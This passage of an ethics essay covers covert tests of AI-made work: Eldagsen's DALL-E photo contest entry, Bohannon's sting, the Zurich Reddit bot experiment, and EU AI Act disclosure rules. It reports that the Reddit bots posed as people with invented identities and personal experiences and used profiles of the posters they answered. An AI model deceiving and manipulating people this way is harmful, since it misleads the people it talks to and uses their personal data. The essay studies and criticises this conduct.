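A registry should also keep old versions, as the American Economic Association's AEA RCT Registry does for randomised trials. One entry there describes an experiment with comments on opinion leaders' social media accounts. The version of 5 January 2026 listed 1,292 accounts. The version of 11 January added 435 "low-attention" accounts for an extra analysis that had begun on 4 December. There may be an innocent reason for registering the analysis five weeks late, but without the version history readers wouldn't know that it was late.

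Registering a test does not protect the judges, so the tester has to notify the organiser separately. The Zurich researchers preregistered their Reddit experiment, but that gave the forum's members no added protection.

### Silence and false statements

Boris Eldagsen, a Berlin photographer, wanted to know whether photography contests were ready for AI images. In December 2022 he entered a picture of two women, made with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, in the Sony World Photography Awards. Eldagsen (2023) writes in his chronology, *Sony World Photography Awards 2023*, that the rules allowed "any device", so he sent the picture without explaining how he had made it. The organisers later asked for a high-resolution file, the date, the publication history and the title. He provided these and volunteered nothing else.

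He was silent about authorship, whereas ticking a box to say he had used a camera would have been a false statement. The difference matters, even though the judge is equally mistaken either way, because organisers can deal with silence by adding a question to the entry form but have no such remedy against entrants who lie in their answers. A covert tester may therefore leave out what nobody asks for, but should answer questions truthfully or withdraw, even if withdrawing gives the secret away.

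Sources disagree about whether Eldagsen crossed this line. Seymour (2023) reports in *The camera never lies?* that Eldagsen's submission described the picture as a "portrait of two women from different generations". That comes close to a false statement, because nobody sat for the picture. But in Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, Eldagsen says he sends contests only an image and a title, and the magazine attributes part of the description to the organisers' press release.

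The organisers said he had deliberately misled them and so invalidated the warranties he gave with his entry. Testers therefore have to read the entry terms as well as the questions they are asked, because a general promise that the entry is the entrant's own work can make silence about AI misleading.

John Bohannon's test of open-access journals is a clearer case. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2016) point out that he falsely declared his submissions original. At least one journal required authors to confirm that no other journal was considering the paper, while he was sending versions of it to hundreds. They argue that an ordinary scientist who did this to a major publisher could expect a publishing ban. But they defend reporters who posed as graduate students to investigate Chinese agencies that sold authorship of papers, because deception was perhaps the only way to get the evidence.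 Few tests of AI work can meet that standard, since open designs can answer most of the same questions.

More venues now ask people to declare their use of AI, so testers have less room to stay silent about it. Since 2023, major journals have generally refused to accept an AI system as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work, and they expect authors to disclose how they used one. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models, and banned misleading claims whether or not anyone had used AI. It also said it was working out severe penalties for authors who submit several slightly different versions of a paper, so anyone testing how much a paper's wording affects its reviews would also need ICLR's permission. The Caine Prize has introduced AI declarations, while Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award accepts AI-assisted stories.

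Testers can also disclose the AI but conceal the study. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account that posted fact-checks under videos and openly called itself an AI agent. Its name, SU Sleuth, "secretly" stood for Stanford University Sleuth. YouTube removed many of the first comments, and the researchers thought this was because of the links or because the account admitted to being a bot. After they dropped the links and posted less often, more comments got through. Users could decide whether to argue with an AI, but the account's description didn't tell them they might be part of an experiment.

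### Who finds out first

Eldagsen told the organisers about his use of AI almost six weeks before he refused the prize, though many news stories gave the impression that he revealed it only when he refused. By his chronology, they told him on 2 March 2023 that he had won, and the next day he emailed them to say that his work had shifted to AI generators and that he wanted to avoid misunderstandings. They let him keep the award and announced it on 14 March. He published a statement about the picture's origin that day, and Talking Pictures' *Boris Eldagsen* (2023) discussed the picture on 1 April, under the title "The Woman Who Never Was". He refused the prize on stage on 13 April.

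Both sides have told the story to their own advantage. The organisers' spokesperson told Seymour that the judging panel knew the image was AI-generated when it gave the award. But according to Talking Pictures, the competition had a single judge, and Eldagsen says he had told nobody at that point, so the judge would have had to work it out or look it up. Eldagsen says in Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023) that he heard in mid-February and immediately told the organisers to disqualify him or hold a public discussion. His own chronology dates this two weeks later, and the passages it quotes from his email propose a discussion but don't mention disqualification. He also says he entered three contests and was a finalist in all of them, but he lodged no plan, so we have only his word that he entered no others.

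The email of 3 March did far more for Eldagsen's rivals than his refusal of the award did, because it gave the organisers eleven days to choose another winner before the announcement, though they decided not to. The competition had drawn over 200,000 entries, and each of its ten category winners received camera equipment and a chance at a further $5,000, according to Inside Imaging. When he refused the award, Eldagsen suggested giving the prize to a photography festival in Odesa, which was generous but didn't help the photographer who would otherwise have won.

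Other testers disclosed their tests mainly for publicity. Autoscience publicly announced its AI system's acceptances without having told the conference about the test. Bohannon never apologised or explained himself to the journals, according to Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib. Eldagsen said he wanted publicity too but, more importantly, he told the organisers while they could still act.

Participants may learn of a test long after the organiser does. Users of r/ChangeMyView learned of the Zurich experiment 40 days after their moderators did. A tester can shorten this delay by drafting the notice to participants beforehand and agreeing on a date to send it.

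### When telling people hurts them

Debriefing can harm people who would otherwise not have known they were deceived. A forum user who changed their mind after reading about a stranger's abuse may doubt the next real survivor after learning that an AI invented the account. A juror may learn that she argued for a story written by AI. The harm can also extend beyond the people in the test. After Bohannon's sting, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, worried that press coverage would cast doubt on peer review everywhere.

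The test causes the distress people feel when they find out about it, so the tester should have counted that distress as a harm before starting. A study is not minimal-risk if it is harmless only while nobody knows about it. Keeping quiet also rarely works if the tester plans to publish, because people then find out from a reporter.

The objection is stronger when the test was trivial. A one-minute letter to each of the 300 magazines that were sent the poem would take five hours of editors' time, on top of the ten they have already lost. Those five hours are hardly a serious harm, though, and an editor who printed the poem certainly needs the letter.

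Testers can also debrief people more gently by writing to judges privately before announcing anything and leaving the judges' names out of the results. The Reddit moderators put a warning above the quoted comment about abuse, and left the other comments up so members could read them in context.

### Journals have no rule on stings

COPE's response to Bohannon in 2013 was mostly about journals and set no rules for testers. COPE promised to check prospective members more carefully, declined to punish journals that were trying to improve, and offered advice to any member that had to retract the fake paper.

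Teixeira da Silva (2021), in *Assessing the Ethics of Stings*, searched the guidelines of COPE, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Council of Science Editors. None had a clause on stings, a complaint that Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2022) repeated. Several of their rules do treat fabricated elements in a paper as unethical, so an editor who discovers a covert AI paper has to apply rules written for fraud, which make no allowance for a tester who planned to withdraw it.

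The closest advice comes from participants in a COPE discussion, who suggested that journals label satirical articles clearly and tag their metadata so that researchers who mine large collections of papers can filter them out. Journals could do the same with any test paper they have already published, since a notice that only human readers can see won't keep the paper out of a dataset.

### What the EU AI Act requires

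Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers only some covert tests. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must make sure that people interacting with a system know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, pictures and sound. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement. Deployers must label deep fakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

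The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads these duties. For a professional tester in the EU who can't rely on an exemption for research, they lead to roughly these results:

| AI work | Duty to tell people |
|---|---|
| Fantasy story entered for a prize | None |
| Research paper that only reviewers can read | None |
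| Research paper published after review | None, if people checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Realistic picture of people in a photography contest | Disclose by the time each viewer first sees it |
| Bot that answers people on a forum | The provider must design it to say that it is an AI |
| Self-published book on climate change that no expert has reviewed | Label it |

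Under the rule for published papers, the Commission counts academic peer review as human review, so a review by people who don't know that a paper is AI-made can exempt the tester from labelling it. But the Commission says the review must include fact-checking, which many reviewers don't do.

Eldagsen's picture would probably count as a deep fake, because the people in a deep fake need only be plausible. An evidently artistic work still needs a disclosure, though it can be a discreet one. Eldagsen had no such duty in 2022, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that nobody has to label older work retroactively. An amateur who enters a contest purely for fun is also exempt.

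The most important exemption for testers covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the outputs of those systems. In the Commission's example, which is very close to a covert entry test, researchers build a talking AI to find out whether people can tell it from a human, and don't have to reveal what it is. It is less clear whether the exemption protects a researcher who uses a commercial chatbot, since its developer didn't build it only for research. A company that enters a contest to advertise its model can hardly claim a purely scientific purpose. It also can't rely on the separate exemption for testing products before release, because that doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

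These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Ethical standards also apply under the research exemption, so a tester can comply with Article 50 and still wrong the people judging the work.

### Publishing the results of an unethical test

The University of Zurich considered the results important and low-risk, and thought suppressing them would be disproportionate. The CMV Mod Team replied that publication would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty for violating a community.

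The university weighed the study's value against its risks. That comparison will nearly always favour publication, because suppressing a paper can't undo harm that has already happened. The moderators also counted the experiments that other people would run if this one led to a published paper. A journal that handles many such studies should count those later experiments too. In Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a research coalition likewise calls on journal editors and peer reviewers, as well as ethics boards, to consider community safety.

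The moderators also argued that the study was badly designed and showed nothing new. Those are reasons for a journal to reject any paper, but they don't help decide what to do with a good study that someone ran unethically. The moderators said they would have objected to such a study too.

Neither side discussed a major drawback of letting researchers drop a study after a scandal, which is that its results disappear from the record, including any that would have embarrassed them. In this case the draft circulated anyway, without the researchers' names, so the public got the main figures and the researchers got little credit. That is a decent compromise, but nobody can easily ask the researchers whether they removed deleted posts from their human baseline. A registry could do better by publishing a short summary of the results with a note on the ethical breach and the names of those responsible.

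### Reusing the Reddit comments

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, using a language model, Llama 3.3, to label the tactics in each. By these labels, 42.9% of the comments made first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a background, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. A model has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, the bots gave false testimony in about 990 comments. The moderators had listed only a handful of examples. The analysis is a good argument for reusing data, because it shows how large the deception was without deceiving anyone else.

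The analysis is less informative about persuasion. The archive doesn't show which model wrote a comment or whether the model had a profile of the poster, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which tactics changed people's minds. Their comparison with human comments relies on earlier studies instead of replies from the same threads. They call confirmation bias especially prevalent, but they found it in 24.4% of comments, and four of the other seven biases they looked for were more common.

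The archive may also be incomplete. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments. If that is right, the analysis is missing about one in seven of them.

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that their study needed no ethics review because it used public posts by machines and contained no identifiable information about people. They add that ignoring such episodes doesn't make them less dangerous. They are probably right about the danger, but their claim about privacy is hasty. Some of the bots based their comments on profiles of the people they were answering, so a comment can reveal something about a person. The paper also prints the openings of several comments, which a reader could use to look for the original thread.

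Other researchers can reasonably reuse data like these if the community's representatives have released them and the same question would otherwise require another covert experiment. They should say how the original researchers got the data, and paraphrase the comments instead of quoting them.
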